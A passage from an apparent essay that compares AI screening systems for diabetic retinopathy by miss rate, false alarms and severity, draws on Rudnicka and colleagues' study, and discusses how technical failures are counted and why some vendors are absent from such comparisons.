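| Remidio | 13.0% | 2.9% | 19.1% |
| MONA | 15.8% | 3.2% | 13.5% |
| Retmarker | 16.3% | 2.3% | 24.6% |

NEC's system missed the fewest patients but had the most false alarms. In the proposed use, human graders would look only at the images a system flags, so NEC's would save them about a quarter of their work and MONA's about three quarters. Which of those two is better depends on how serious it is to miss a patient. EyeArt is better than EyeCheckup either way, because it did better in all three columns.

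Some of the rankings change in the severity column. Retmarker missed the most referrals overall, but it missed only about 45 of the 1,978 cases of proliferative disease, while OphtAI missed about 83. About three quarters of all referrals were for mild retinopathy with signs of damage near the centre of the retina, so the overall figure mostly reflects how well each system detects these patients.

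Rudnicka and colleagues' main tables give each system's rates but no discordant counts. Readers can still work out an upper limit on the p-value for this pair. If the two systems shared no misses, the discordant cases would split about 83 to 45, giving a p-value of roughly 0.001, and any shared misses would make the p-value smaller. The difference would therefore remain significant after a correction for all 28 pairs of systems, although some patients appear more than once, which weakens the evidence a little.

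The tables also count technical failures as positive results. This makes sense for screening, because a person would look at any image the software could not process. But it also credits a system with finding disease when the system failed to process a sick patient's image, so the scorecard should report technical failures separately.

Naming vendors may discourage the weaker ones from taking part. Seventeen of the 25 invited companies are missing from the English results, and Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that some may have feared a poor score. Others may have lacked the time or the right product. The study lists every company it invited, so buyers can ask the absent ones why they declined, and testers could give each an empty row on the scorecard.

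Comparisons that name the systems are still uncommon, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*. The paper describes one that used images from Tanzania to test three of the systems in the English study and a fourth, SELENA+, whose maker had not taken part in that study. Ong, Taribagil and colleagues found that seven of 36 approved AI devices for analysing eye images had no published evidence of how well they performed.

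Companies have a fairer complaint that old results can stay attached to a product's name after an update. The English study gives version numbers for only three of the eight systems in its results. Cleland and colleagues propose repeating comparisons as new versions appear, which would let a company that did badly add a row for its newer version beside the old one.
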